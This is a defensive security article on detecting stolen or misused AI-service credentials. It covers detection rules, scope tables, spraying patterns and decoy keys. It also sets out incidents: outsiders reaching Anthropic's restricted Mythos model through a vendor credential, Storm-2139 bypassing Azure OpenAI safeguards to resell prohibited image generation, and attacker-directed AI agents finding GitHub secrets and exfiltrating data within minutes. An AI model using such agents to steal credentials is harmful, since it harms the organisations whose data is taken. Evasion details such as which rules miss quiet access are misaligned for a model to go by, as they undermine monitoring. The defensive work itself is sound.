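Refusals are the easiest of these signals to turn into a rule. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) counts the access-denied errors in Bedrock's invocation logs for each combination of user, model and account, and raises an alert when a count exceeds three. Elastic rates the alert "high", with a risk score of 73, because the user may be trying to get around the limits of the approved models or run up costs.

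A person who picks the wrong model and tries again once or twice stays below the threshold, but a program may retry a refused call automatically and reach four refusals within seconds. One wrong line in a settings file can therefore produce a high-severity alert. Elastic lists user misunderstandings and overly strict policies as the likely causes of false alarms. Overly strict policies may be a common cause with contractors, because a new contractor's permissions are often incomplete in the first week.

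The query ignores the order of the attempts, although Elastic describes them as "successive". Four refusals scattered among a thousand successful calls count the same as four in a row. The query also has no time window of its own, so the result depends on how much of the log the SIEM searches at each run. If it searches a month of logs, four refusals spread over that month count the same as four in ten minutes, though the two patterns mean quite different things.

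The grouping key leaves a bigger gap, because the rule counts refusals separately for each user and model. A user who tries ten forbidden models three times each collects 30 refusals, but no count goes above three, so the rule doesn't fire. An additional rule that counted how many different models each user was refused would detect this after a handful of attempts.

Professional thieves may not trigger the rule either. The attackers in Brucato's 2024 report needed only one response to learn whether a stolen key worked, and a thief with many keys can try another after a refusal. The rule is probably better at catching a curious contractor, or an intruder who has only one key and badly wants a particular model.

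### An inference key that deletes guardrails

The guardrail deletion in Larkfield's log succeeded, so a count of refusals would not include it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* (2026), a rule published in July, detects requests of this kind made with Bedrock's bearer keys. These keys are meant for inference but often carry much broader permissions, so AWS may not refuse a thief who uses one to delete a guardrail.

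A single CloudTrail record triggers the rule if the request went to Bedrock, the caller used a bearer key, and the action is on a list of eight. Six of these actions delete resources: guardrails, custom models, imported models, model-customisation jobs, reserved capacity, and endpoints for models from AWS's marketplace. The other two delete or replace the invocation logging settings.

The rule has no threshold and fires whether or not the request succeeded. Elastic argues that an attempt to delete a guardrail with an inference key is suspicious even when AWS denies it, which seems right. A person may accidentally choose a forbidden model from a menu, but few people would delete a guardrail by accident, especially with a key made for chat requests.

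The rule is in effect a scope table with a single row, which allows bearer keys to be used only for inference. It uses the type of credential instead of the purpose of the access, so an organisation can switch it on without recording anything about its contractors. But because it treats all bearer keys alike, it can't detect whether Larkfield's key called a model that belongs to another project.

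The list of eight actions also omits `UpdateGuardrail`, which someone could use to make a guardrail block less, although Elastic has a separate rule for weakened guardrails. The list can also cause false alarms. The action that replaces the logging settings also turns logging on, so an engineer who legitimately turned it on with a bearer key would trigger a high-severity alert.

An organisation could raise an alert for every request made with a bearer key except inference requests, instead of only those on the list. This would also cover actions that AWS adds later, but it would produce more false alarms, since ordinary programs sometimes list the available models before they call one. For a customer or contractor whose software the organisation knows, the stricter rule is probably worth the extra alerts.

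Elastic expects some false alarms from automation that deliberately manages Bedrock with a bearer key, and it suggests excluding known maintenance principals after checking them. Excluding a whole principal is risky, because anyone who steals its key can then delete anything without triggering an alert. It is safer to exclude one action on one resource, such as the nightly removal of a test model.

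If the alert is genuine, the analyst has to find out whether and when the caller disabled logging or guardrails. The invocation log may be missing prompts from that period that would show what the caller did next.

### The first use of an administrative method

Larkfield's lead tester reads the results for the first time on a Monday morning. The request is approved and the system allows it, but a rule that looks for new activity would still flag it. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes one such rule in Security Command Center, "New AI API Method". The rule flags administrative activity on AI services that is new for a principal in a given organisation, folder or project, or that the principal has not carried out "in a while". Google doesn't define how long that is.

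The finding lists the account, the method and the AI resource. It also includes the caller's address, region and client software, and any service account key. The example finding has low severity. Google tells analysts to find out whether the action was warranted and whether the account's legitimate owner took it. An analyst with a scope table can check whether the action was warranted in a few seconds, instead of having to find and ask the employee who manages the contractor.

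Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI model invocation* covers inference in a similar way. It reports a cloud identity that calls an AI model for the first time, compares the call with a 30-day training period and suppresses repeat alerts for five days. Its severity is only "informational".

Both companies are right to rate these alerts so low, since every honest third party uses each method for the first time at some point. An organisation with 50 third parties, each with three principals that use four methods, will see 600 first uses even if every request is within the approved scope. A scope table makes detecting first uses much more useful, because the SIEM can then record new in-scope requests without an alert and raise the severity of new out-of-scope requests.

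Novelty rules also stop alerting on a method once a principal has used it, so an intruder who gets past the first alert may not trigger another. The scope table doesn't change with use, so an unapproved request fails the check no matter how many times it has been made.

### The Mythos access of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Access went to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

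Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim of access is fairly solid.

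SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to locate the model. The Next Web reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's addresses for other models.

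Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it was looking into a report that outsiders had reached the model through the systems of one of its vendors (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). The company also said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It was not clear which vendor was involved (Jungco, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

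Most of the published rules described above would probably not have triggered an alert. The group made inference calls, which is what an evaluator's credential is for, so neither a key-purpose rule nor Google's rule for new administrative methods applies. Palo Alto Networks' rule flags an identity's first call to an AI model, and a contractor who evaluates models has presumably made many. The denied-model rule requires at least four refusals, and a correct guess with a valid credential produces none.

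The group may have made some wrong guesses before getting in. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model*, writes that the group had apparently made many attempts since the model's debut. That is hard to reconcile with access on the first day, unless all the attempts fell within a few hours. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System* lists testing likely endpoints among the wider community's methods. If group members did try several addresses on Anthropic's servers, counting how many different addresses they requested that didn't exist might have flagged them before they gained access.

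A rule that checked every prompt for dangerous requests, such as hacking, would have found little to flag. The group used the model for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection.

The most promising check uses the model column of a scope table. If Anthropic or the vendor had a list of the principals approved for Mythos, a rule could have checked each successful inference call to Mythos against it and raised an alert on the first call from an unlisted principal. The rule would have required an inference log, from Anthropic or a gateway in the vendor's environment, that recorded at least the principal and the model or endpoint. It would not have required a baseline or a minimum number of calls, and the group could not have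 avoided the alert by sending harmless prompts.

This works only if the contractor's principal was not approved for Mythos. The group had to guess the model's address, which suggests that nobody had given the contractor access to it, but the press accounts don't settle this. If the contractor was evaluating Mythos, the model column would have matched. The rule would then have had to use the network column, since several people in different places were presumably using one person's access. But if all their traffic passed through the vendor's systems, Anthropic's log might show only the vendor's network address. The individual addresses would be in the vendor's log, and the vendor would have had to check them.

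The list of organisations would have been easy to draw up at launch, since there were only about 50, but a list of people would have been harder. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across those companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). A table that grants access to whole organisations can't be used to detect an employee who shares a credential with friends unless it also lists networks.

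Public accounts don't show what monitoring was in place. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), took the incident as proof that Anthropic wasn't detecting the access, and called poor anomaly detection for such a model "wildly irresponsible". His inference is plausible, because Bloomberg reported that the group still had access after two weeks. But it could also be that a rule fired and nobody acted on the alert, that a rule ran only on Anthropic's side, or that a vendor kept no usable log, and each of these problems needs a different fix. Summer Fowler, another IANS specialist, recommends logs that show which model an outsider accessed and why. A log can record which model was accessed, but the reason has to come from the purpose column.

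### Endpoint inventories

A scope table can only restrict access to endpoints that somebody has listed. An *endpoint inventory* is a register of every address where an organisation accepts requests. It records each address's model, owner, status (public, restricted, in testing or retired) and approved third parties.

A rule can compare this register with the log in both directions. If an address returns a successful response but is missing from the register, somebody has put a service online without telling the people who monitor it. If an outsider reaches a restricted address and is not on its list, the request is unapproved, whatever the status code. The rule should also check retired addresses, which should return only 404s. A successful response from one means somebody forgot to switch something off.

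The register has to be ready before the launch. In the Mythos case, the group reportedly got in on the day of the announcement, so a register updated every Friday could have been days late. The safest arrangement is probably to require a register entry before going live, with the deployment software blocking any address that lacks an owner or a list of approved principals.

A provider could give restricted models random addresses, which are harder to guess than predictable ones. This would slow down outsiders, but an address also appears in settings files, documentation and the logs of everyone who legitimately uses it, and any of those can leak. A secret address is therefore a weak substitute for a permission check. The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor, and an address that was harder to guess would not have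 closed that gap for long.

Companies can build a first inventory from their own records. The settings of the gateway in front of the models list the addresses it forwards, and three months of logs show which addresses responded to requests. Each difference between the two is worth investigating. Requests to an address that appears only in the logs may be bypassing the gateway.

### When the table goes out of date

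The main practical objection to scope tables is that they become outdated. Contractors take on new tasks, engineers replace models, and offices change their internet provider. An organisation with 50 third parties, three rows for each and six columns to check would have 900 entries to maintain. If 2% of the correct entries became outdated each month and nobody fixed them, about 100 would be wrong after half a year. Analysts who keep getting alerts about approved work will soon stop trusting the rule.

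Entries that have become too narrow cause false alerts, so somebody complains and somebody corrects them. Entries that have become too wide do more damage because they cause no alerts. If Larkfield finishes its tests in May and its entry has no end date, requests from a thief who finds the key in September will count as in scope. With end dates, the more likely error is an entry that expires too early, which people will notice. If an entry expires on 30 June, a contractor who is still working on 1 July will set off an alert and ask for an extension.

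A program could remove much of the table's upkeep by exporting each principal's current permissions every night and rewriting the rows to match. But if permissions are the only source, everything the system allows counts as approved, and the table can't be used to detect requests that the system allows but nobody approved. For a Bedrock bearer key, the export could include permission to delete guardrails. In the Mythos case, the call succeeded, so the group presumably had a credential with the necessary permission. A table copied from permissions would have listed that access as approved.

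Contracts state the purpose, the end date and usually some description of the work, but they hardly ever name a principal or an API action. Someone has to translate a phrase like "evaluation of the refund assistant" into models, actions and endpoints once, when the parties sign. After that, a program can keep the technical details current, such as which principals belong to Larkfield and which address serves `support-3`.

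The program can also compare the contract with the permissions. If no contract requires a permission, the organisation can consider removing it, often before anyone misuses it. If a contracted task has no matching permission, the contractor's requests will be refused in the first week, and the denied-model rule will report the refusals as a high-severity alert unless the organisation fixes the mismatch first.

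A table entry such as "all models" approves every restricted model on the day it goes live. Such an entry can look reasonable for a long-standing evaluator because it avoids an update for each new version. However, entries for restricted models should use exact names, even if the rest of the table uses patterns.

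## Failed logins and credentials in the wrong hands

A scope table lists what a principal may do, but it can't establish who is holding the credential. Someone still trying to get a working credential usually leaves failed logins in the log, but once they have one, they log in successfully and the log shows at most a change in how the credential is used.

Microsoft Tech Community reports that identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity observed on AI workloads in Azure, compared with 52% for malicious link injection and 16% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules). The 10% may well be too low, because activity from a stolen but valid key looks much like a customer's normal use.

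### Three attacks on a login page

In a *guessing* attack, someone tries many passwords on one account. Many systems lock an account after about ten failures, so attackers often turn to *password spraying*, trying one common password on many accounts. In *credential stuffing*, they try username and password pairs leaked from other websites, hoping people have reused them.

Suppose a company has a login page for its vendors, with 500 accounts, and records one of these events in an hour:

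| Event | Most failures on one account | Most names tried from one address | Names tried in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses at one account, each from a different address | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| One common password tried on all 500 accounts from one address | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 3,000 leaked pairs tried from 1,000 addresses | 1 | 3 | 3,000 |
| A nightly job that retries an old password 600 times | 600 | 1 | 1 |

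A rule that alerts when an account reaches ten failures catches the guessing but misses the spraying, because no account fails more than once. To catch the spraying, a rule has to group by source address and count the different accounts that fail. With a limit of 20 accounts, it would fire early in the attack. If it counted failures instead, the nightly job would set it off too.

Neither rule catches the leaked pairs, because the attacker has spread them over many addresses. Counting the names that fail across the whole login page each hour does catch them, if the company knows the normal number. Most of the 3,000 names also don't exist on a site with 500 accounts, which helps distinguish credential stuffing from a spike in failed logins by real users. If the attacker's program sends the same client software name from every address, grouping the attempts by that name can link them.

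Spraying works because the attacker needs only one weak account. If 1% of the 500 accounts use the chosen password, the attacker gets into about five. Even if each account has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. A patient attacker can spread the 500 attempts over two days, or about ten accounts an hour. The limit of 20 then works only with a longer window, such as a day.

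When logins to many accounts fail from one address, the most common harmless cause is an office whose staff share an internet connection. If the vendor's passwords all expire on the same morning, 40 people's logins may fail within minutes. Most of them will soon log in successfully from the same address, whereas an attacker trying common passwords across many accounts rarely gets into more than a few.

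IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) describes an October 2026 case, reported by the security firm Huntress, in which one address was used to spray passwords at four law firms over two days. The attempts locked two accounts, so the attacker had presumably tried several passwords on each. Huntress saw no successful user login from the address. Each law firm could see only the attempts against its own accounts, but Huntress could compare all four firms. A day later, the same address was used with a working credential in a much larger intrusion.

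### Failed API keys

Passwords can be guessed because people choose them, but a random API key is practically impossible to guess. A key with 128 random bits is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Even if a provider had a billion working keys and an attacker tried a million guesses a second, the first correct guess would take about 10¹⁶ years on average.

A burst of failed keys usually means that a key has expired, or that a customer has replaced it and forgotten a program that still uses the old one. Such a program may fail every five minutes for weeks. The other important possibility is that somebody is testing a list of old stolen keys, but a burst almost never means that somebody is guessing.

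To separate these, the provider's log needs to identify the key that failed. Storing the key itself would be dangerous, but a provider can store a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the key, and compare it with the hashes of all the keys it has ever issued. A failed key then falls into one of these groups:

- **Expired or replaced.** The old hash still leads to a customer, and the provider can tell that customer which key to update.
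- **Revoked after a theft.** Whoever is using it may be the thief, so even one attempt is worth recording with its source address.
- **Never issued.** Typing errors, sample keys copied from documentation and keys for another company's service all end up here.

To detect someone trying a list of stolen keys, the rule groups attempts by source address and counts the different keys, much as it counts different accounts for spraying. Forty old keys from 30 customers, each tried once from the same address, are probably a stolen list, whereas one old key that fails 2,000 times from a customer's usual server is a maintenance problem. The analyst should first look for any key that worked from the suspicious address, because the customer it belongs to now has an intruder.

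Old lists are worth testing because organisations are slow to revoke leaked keys. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked GitHub app keys that still worked, some with administrator access. GitGuardian presumably had to try the keys to find this out, so honest researchers can trigger the same rule as thieves. So can an application that lets users enter their own keys, because many different keys then arrive from one server. Researchers and application operators can identify themselves to the AI provider in advance, which a thief can't easily do.

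Thieves who test keys against many services, like those in Brucato's 2024 report, cause only a few failures at each one. A limit of 40 keys per address would therefore be too high for a small provider, and five keys from unrelated customers may be enough to justify an alert.

A working credential can also fail because the thief tries it in the wrong place. In the October intrusion, the attacker tried a backup vendor's credential on 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade. Most of them didn't use the vendor's products, and the attempts failed wherever its application wasn't installed, according to Huntress's findings in Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026). A single login attempt from an application the organisation has never installed is enough reason to investigate, so this check doesn't need a threshold.

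### A valid credential with a new user

The vendor in that intrusion was ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service copies customers' mail and files from Microsoft 365. The service logs in to each customer's *tenant*, the customer's separate part of Microsoft's cloud, as a program with broad permissions. On 15 October 2026 somebody used the program's credential to log in from RouterHosting, a hosting company, whereas the program's traffic normally came from private addresses inside Azure. By the next evening, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised logins in 162 tenants.

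Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group attempted logins at more than 2,250 tenants and that Microsoft describes it as aligned with the Chinese state.

The affected customers had no failed passwords to count, and no second check stopped the attacker, because programs don't answer such checks. The clearest sign was the new network. It is one of several changes that can indicate a new user, and all of them have ordinary explanations:

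| Change | Common harmless cause | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New country or network operator | A VPN, staff travel, or a cloud service that sends traffic out through a new address | The vendor's list of its outgoing addresses, or a trip that the vendor confirms |
| New client software | A contractor's new laptop or a software update | A device record or release date that matches the change |
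| Travel too fast to be real | A VPN switched on during the working day | Proof that both logins came from the same registered device |
| Return after dormancy | A quarterly report or yearly audit | The job's schedule and the server it ran on last time |
| A long-term key where short-lived ones are the norm | A developer testing at a desk | The key's creator, creation date and purpose |
| Retrieval of keys | A software deployment or planned key replacement | A deployment record that names the same keys |

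Analysts should send questions for the vendor to a contact recorded in advance, because a thief who controls the contractor's account could answer a message sent to that account.

A rule that flags every login from a new IP address produces many false alarms, because cloud services often change the addresses they send traffic from. The *network operator*, the company that runs the block of addresses, changes much less often. If a program has always run in Azure, its first login from a small hosting company is therefore a strong sign of credential misuse, but a new operator means very little for a salesperson who works from hotels.

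The check fails if the thief rents a server from the same cloud company or if the log record has no source address. In one ConnectWise customer's tenant, another of the vendor's applications made itself a global administrator about two and a half hours before the first logins from RouterHosting, and the record of that change had no source address. Huntress didn't establish that the same attacker was responsible for both.

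A rule on client software should normally alert when the program changes, such as from the vendor's backup software to a general Python script, and ignore version numbers. A customer who moves from version 1.50.0 of a library to 1.51.0 has probably just updated it. The ConnectWise attackers used common tools, and IntelFusions warns that the tools' names are weak indicators on their own. The rule is more useful for a vendor that runs one program than for a contractor who experiments with five.

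The **impossible travel** rule divides the distance between two logins by the time between them and flags the pair if the implied speed is above a limit. London and Singapore are about 10,850 km apart, so logins 40 minutes apart imply a speed of over 16,000 km/h, which no airliner can reach. If the limit is 1,000 km/h, the rule misses a thief who waits 12 hours, because the implied speed is then about 900 km/h.

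The rule also needs a minimum distance, because location databases contain errors. If two logins are a minute apart, a 50 km error implies travel at 3,000 km/h. With a minimum of 500 km, the rule would ignore that error but still flag logins from London and Singapore. The rule makes sense only for accounts used by people, because one program may legitimately run in Virginia and Frankfurt at the same time.

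Impossible travel is more convincing when both places use the same *session token*, the credential a service issues after a successful login. Attackers can steal tokens with a fake login page that passes the victim's password and second check to the real site, then keeps the token the site returns. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the share of such phishing and token-theft attacks more than doubled in the first half of 2026 but remained fairly small. A phone that moves from office Wi-Fi to a mobile network also changes address during a session, but the session does not usually switch from a phone browser to a Python script.

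**Dormancy.** With only 30 days of history, a key unused for five weeks looks the same as one unused for two years. Storing each credential's last-used date separately from the log avoids this. The limit can then match how often the job runs, for instance 45 days for a monthly report and 100 days for a quarterly one. A key past its limit is also a good candidate for revocation, which removes the problem before anyone has to investigate it.

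**Key type.** If a vendor's programs normally use short-lived credentials, a call made with a long-term key is worth checking, even if its volume and model are normal. The key may belong to an old job that nobody moved to the new system, but it may also have leaked years ago or been created recently by an intruder. The key's creation record is usually enough to tell these cases apart quickly.

An intruder who uses one key to read others from a secrets store can keep working after the organisation revokes the first. The number of different secrets read is more informative than the total number of reads, because an application may fetch the same three secrets every time it starts. If that application suddenly reads 80 different secrets in ten minutes, someone may be copying the whole store.

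Creating secrets has a similar effect. In the tenant where the ConnectWise application promoted itself, a script added secrets with 2028 expiry dates to two other applications, one of which managed other companies' systems. The whole sequence took about five minutes. Replacing ConnectWise's credential would not have disabled the added secrets, so a rule on secret creation would have been useful even if it fired too late to stop the script.

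AI gateways can expose many keys at once. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models from different companies, and its master key controls it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used an unrevoked master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software package. An organisation that looked only for unusual model calls would not have been monitoring the token theft or the package's publication.

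### When a whole vendor shares one key

All these comparisons depend on each credential having one normal user. If twenty people at a vendor share a key, the log combines them into one principal that works from several cities, at odd hours and on twenty laptops, and a thief's activity can easily fit that pattern.

Sharing the key also produces more false alarms. Suppose each employee gets a new laptop every three years and works from a new country twice a year. A personal credential would show a new device or country a little over twice a year, and the shared key would show almost one a week. An impossible-travel rule would fire whenever people in London and Singapore worked on the same morning, so somebody would soon switch it off.

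The best remedy is a separate credential for each person, which lets the customer see who made each call and remove one person's access without interrupting the others. Vendors sometimes resist this because their staff changes often or the customer charges for each account. If employees share a credential, the vendor can send all its traffic through its own gateway, which checks each employee's identity and logs their name. The customer still sees one principal, but the vendor can match a suspicious call to a person by its time and request identifier.

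This helps only if the contract states how long the vendor keeps its log and how quickly it must answer. A name that the vendor types into a free-text field is weaker evidence, like the team label in the CloudTrail record. The customer should also require calls to come from the gateway's address, so that a thief with a copy of the key would also have to get into the vendor's network.

If the vendor has no gateway, the customer can still compare the number of networks using a key with the number of people who share it. A key shared by three testers should rarely be active on eight networks in one hour. This check catches wide sharing of the kind reported in the Mythos case, but it won't catch one former employee who kept the key. That person looks the same in the log as current staff who work from home, so the vendor has to replace the key whenever somebody leaves.

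ConnectWise had the opposite arrangement, in which many customers depended on one vendor's credential. IntelFusions notes that the credential was stored in ConnectWise's tenant, where customers could neither protect nor replace it. Customers could switch off the application in their own tenants, as Huntress advised. But a customer that checked only its user login log would have missed the intrusion, because Microsoft lists logins by programs separately.

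A customer that found the login could confirm that an attacker had used the credential, but couldn't be sure of everything the attacker had read. Huntress saw no sign of access to mail or files in the one audit log it reviewed in detail. However, reading a tenant's directory through Microsoft's interface leaves no audit record.

### Storm-2139 and the resale of Azure OpenAI keys

The best-known legal case about stolen AI credentials concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to reach AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they changed what the services would produce and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images. Many of the images were sexual,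 and some showed celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

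The seizure led some members to accuse each other. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that others ran a proxy with more than 3,500 users and stole Azure keys. The sender may have been trying to shift blame, so the number isn't reliable. The use of a proxy is better supported, because *Storm-2139*, a profile in the malware database Malpedia, also describes one. It adds that the group took keys from US companies and made images with OpenAI's DALL-E model.

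Microsoft didn't explain in its announcement how it first noticed the misuse. Once the group had valid keys, rules based on failed keys would have had few failures to detect. A victim's log could have shown a new network and client program, and perhaps image requests from a customer that had previously requested only text.

Microsoft could in principle have looked for a single source address making successful calls for many unrelated principals, which happens when a proxy sends requests with many customers' keys. No single customer could see this pattern. Like the rule for spraying, a rule to detect it would group by source and count different principals, but it would use successful calls instead of failures. A software company that runs applications for its clients with their own keys would look the same, so the provider would need a list of such companies. A group that gave each key its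 own outgoing address would avoid the rule.

### From a GitHub search to stolen data in five minutes

Storm-2139's method of finding keys in public places has since become easier to automate. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets. An application secret works like a program's password. Anyone who has it can act as the application in its owner's tenant, with the application's permissions.

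The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing an organisation's security by attacking it. A person sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and by August the attackers were using it to look for secrets. Zorz reports that the attackers used the valid secrets to steal storage keys, AI service keys and the contents of Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets.

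In the fastest case, an agent found a leaked secret on GitHub and logged in as the application. Its first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it had corrected the version and the requests worked. It began taking data five minutes after it started the search. These details come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so has an interest in making the danger look urgent. The timings, however, come from Microsoft's investigation.

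A rule for failed logins would probably have missed this. The agent may have tried other secrets first, but any failures would have appeared in the logs of the organisations that owned those secrets. The failed Key Vault requests were also a poor warning, because a legitimate program with outdated software fails in the same way, and the agent fixed the error in less than half a minute.

The successful login was more useful evidence, at least if the application normally ran on a known network, and so was the retrieval of secrets if the application didn't normally read them. But a rule that runs every ten minutes could easily have been too late, as in the November 2025 intrusion on AWS. To respond sooner, the organisation would need a rule that checks each login as it arrives and can block the application without human approval. Automatic blocking would be reasonable for an application with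 one fixed network but risky for one that moves between clouds, because a false alarm would stop a working service.

A late alert still has some value because the organisation can revoke the application secret and every other key that the agent read, including keys for AI services, before somebody uses or sells them. To do so, it needs a log of which secrets the application retrieved. Other intrusions leave more time. The FBI reported that some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, which is long enough for a ten-minute rule to fire and for someone to respond.

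Microsoft also saw one address log in to several organisations' tenants from 28 October onwards with application credentials that nobody had revoked. Jones (2026) adds in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that in one case the attackers took data from storage accounts and misused Azure AI services. The activity overlapped with a campaign against clients of managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems. Jones (2026) had reported that campaign two days earlier in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*. Counting the different tenants each address logged in to across the provider might have exposed this address, but a client would have seen only the login to its own tenant.

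Attackers can search for credentials using tools that only run ordinary commands and read web pages. GitGuardian catalogued about 45 AI attack frameworks, counting variants, and only four came with a scanner for secrets. This also makes planted credentials useful as alarms, since an agent that tries whatever credentials it finds may try those too.

The five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, so the secret could already have been public for days or years. If it had been public for even a week, the organisation could have run the same search first and revoked it.

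## Decoy credentials and the speed of abuse

A thief who finds a credential usually has to try it to learn whether it works. Defenders can therefore leave a *decoy credential*, also called a canary token, where a thief is likely to look. The decoy has no legitimate use, so a single attempt to use it justifies an alert.

A rule for a real key has to separate a thief's calls from ordinary ones. A key that makes 40 calls an hour makes about 29,000 a month, so a rule that wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them raises about three false alarms a month. A decoy key has no ordinary calls, so its rule can flag every call without a baseline or threshold and still raise very few harmless alerts. Those come mostly from researchers who test leaked keys, or from employees who find the key in an old settings file and try it.

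### Building a decoy

A decoy AWS key has to be a real credential for a principal that can't do anything. AWS couldn't match a made-up key to an account, so attempts to use it would not appear in the organisation's log. To make a decoy, the organisation creates a user or role, attaches a policy that denies every action on every resource, and generates a key. A principal with no policy would have no permissions either, but an explicit denial overrides any permission that somebody later grants by mistake.

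One request, `GetCallerIdentity`, succeeds anyway. It returns the account and principal behind a key, and AWS answers it for any valid key, whatever the policy. The thief learns that the key is real, and the organisation gets a log record with the caller's IP address and client software.

The rule matches any single event from the decoy's principal. It must include failed requests, since AWS refuses nearly everything else the thief tries. The organisation should also turn on data events, because CloudTrail otherwise omits attempts to call a model through `bedrock-mantle`. In an account that contains only decoys, the extra logging costs almost nothing.

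However, a separate account can reveal the decoy. An AWS key's identifier encodes the account number, so a thief can check that number against a list of accounts known to hold decoys without contacting AWS. An organisation's own little-known account is harder to recognise than one a vendor uses for many customers.

How long a decoy key stays valid should depend on where it is hidden. A web server can generate a separate short-lived decoy for each visitor, but a decoy in a published file has to be a long-term key, because a thief may come back to it weeks later.

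### Placement and the source of a leak

Decoys belong where thieves already search, such as settings files, code repositories and secrets stores. They also have to blend in, so Tracebit, which sells decoys, matches their contents, names and locations to the surrounding files.

If each decoy exists in only one place, an alert also identifies the place that leaked. The retailer that hired Larkfield could use three:

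| Decoy | Only copy | Likely meaning of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | A settings file sent to Larkfield | Someone has searched Larkfield's files |
| Key 2 | The software package that runs the refund tests | Someone has downloaded and searched the package |
| Key 3 | The retailer's own secrets store | An intruder or a curious employee is reading secrets |

The retailer would get the first alert without access to Larkfield's logs, which is useful because vendors often leak keys where their clients can't see it. Techzine describes a contractor's public account on Docker Hub, a website for sharing packaged software, that had 70 repositories with exposed secrets from several clients' projects, including AWS keys and OpenAI tokens. The clients' monitoring didn't cover the account, but a decoy among those files would probably have alerted a client to the leak.

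The alert doesn't identify the thief, and it may not show exactly where the leak happened. If Larkfield passed its settings file to a subcontractor who lost it, the alert would still point to Larkfield.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes how his team at the security firm Dragos tested which AI providers leaked their customers' prompts. The team put unique decoy secrets, such as AWS keys and passwords, into about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The decoys exposed intruders at at least three providers, none of which had noticed, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then removed three from its platform, as Cornelißen reports in *Dragos* (2026).

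### Three hundred images on eight registries

The most detailed measurements of how quickly thieves try leaked keys come from Stony Brook researchers Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis. Over four months they published 300 *container images*, which package software with everything needed to run it. According to Markovic, all 300 were copies of the official image of nginx, a common web server, and the researchers spread them over eight public registries, including Docker Hub. Each image contained decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

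The researchers didn't advertise the images, but the AWS keys received over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 addresses. That averages about 470 calls per key over the whole study, fewer than Elastic's Bedrock rule requires in one hour. A decoy rule would have fired on the first call. One person can rent hundreds of addresses, so the number of thieves can't be inferred from the number of addresses.

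In the first round, the researchers put 100 images on Docker Hub and measured the time from publication to the first use of each AWS key:

| Measure | Time after publication |
|---|---|
| Fastest first use | 7.86 seconds |
| Median first use | 51 seconds |
| 93% of keys used | Within 5 minutes |
| All keys used | Within 15 minutes |

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis worked out how the bots could be so fast. Docker Hub has an address that lists newly published and updated images. A bot reads the list, then fetches each image's manifest, which includes its build history. The bot uses that history to identify which layers probably contain credentials. It downloads only those layers and searches them for strings that look like keys, all within a few seconds.

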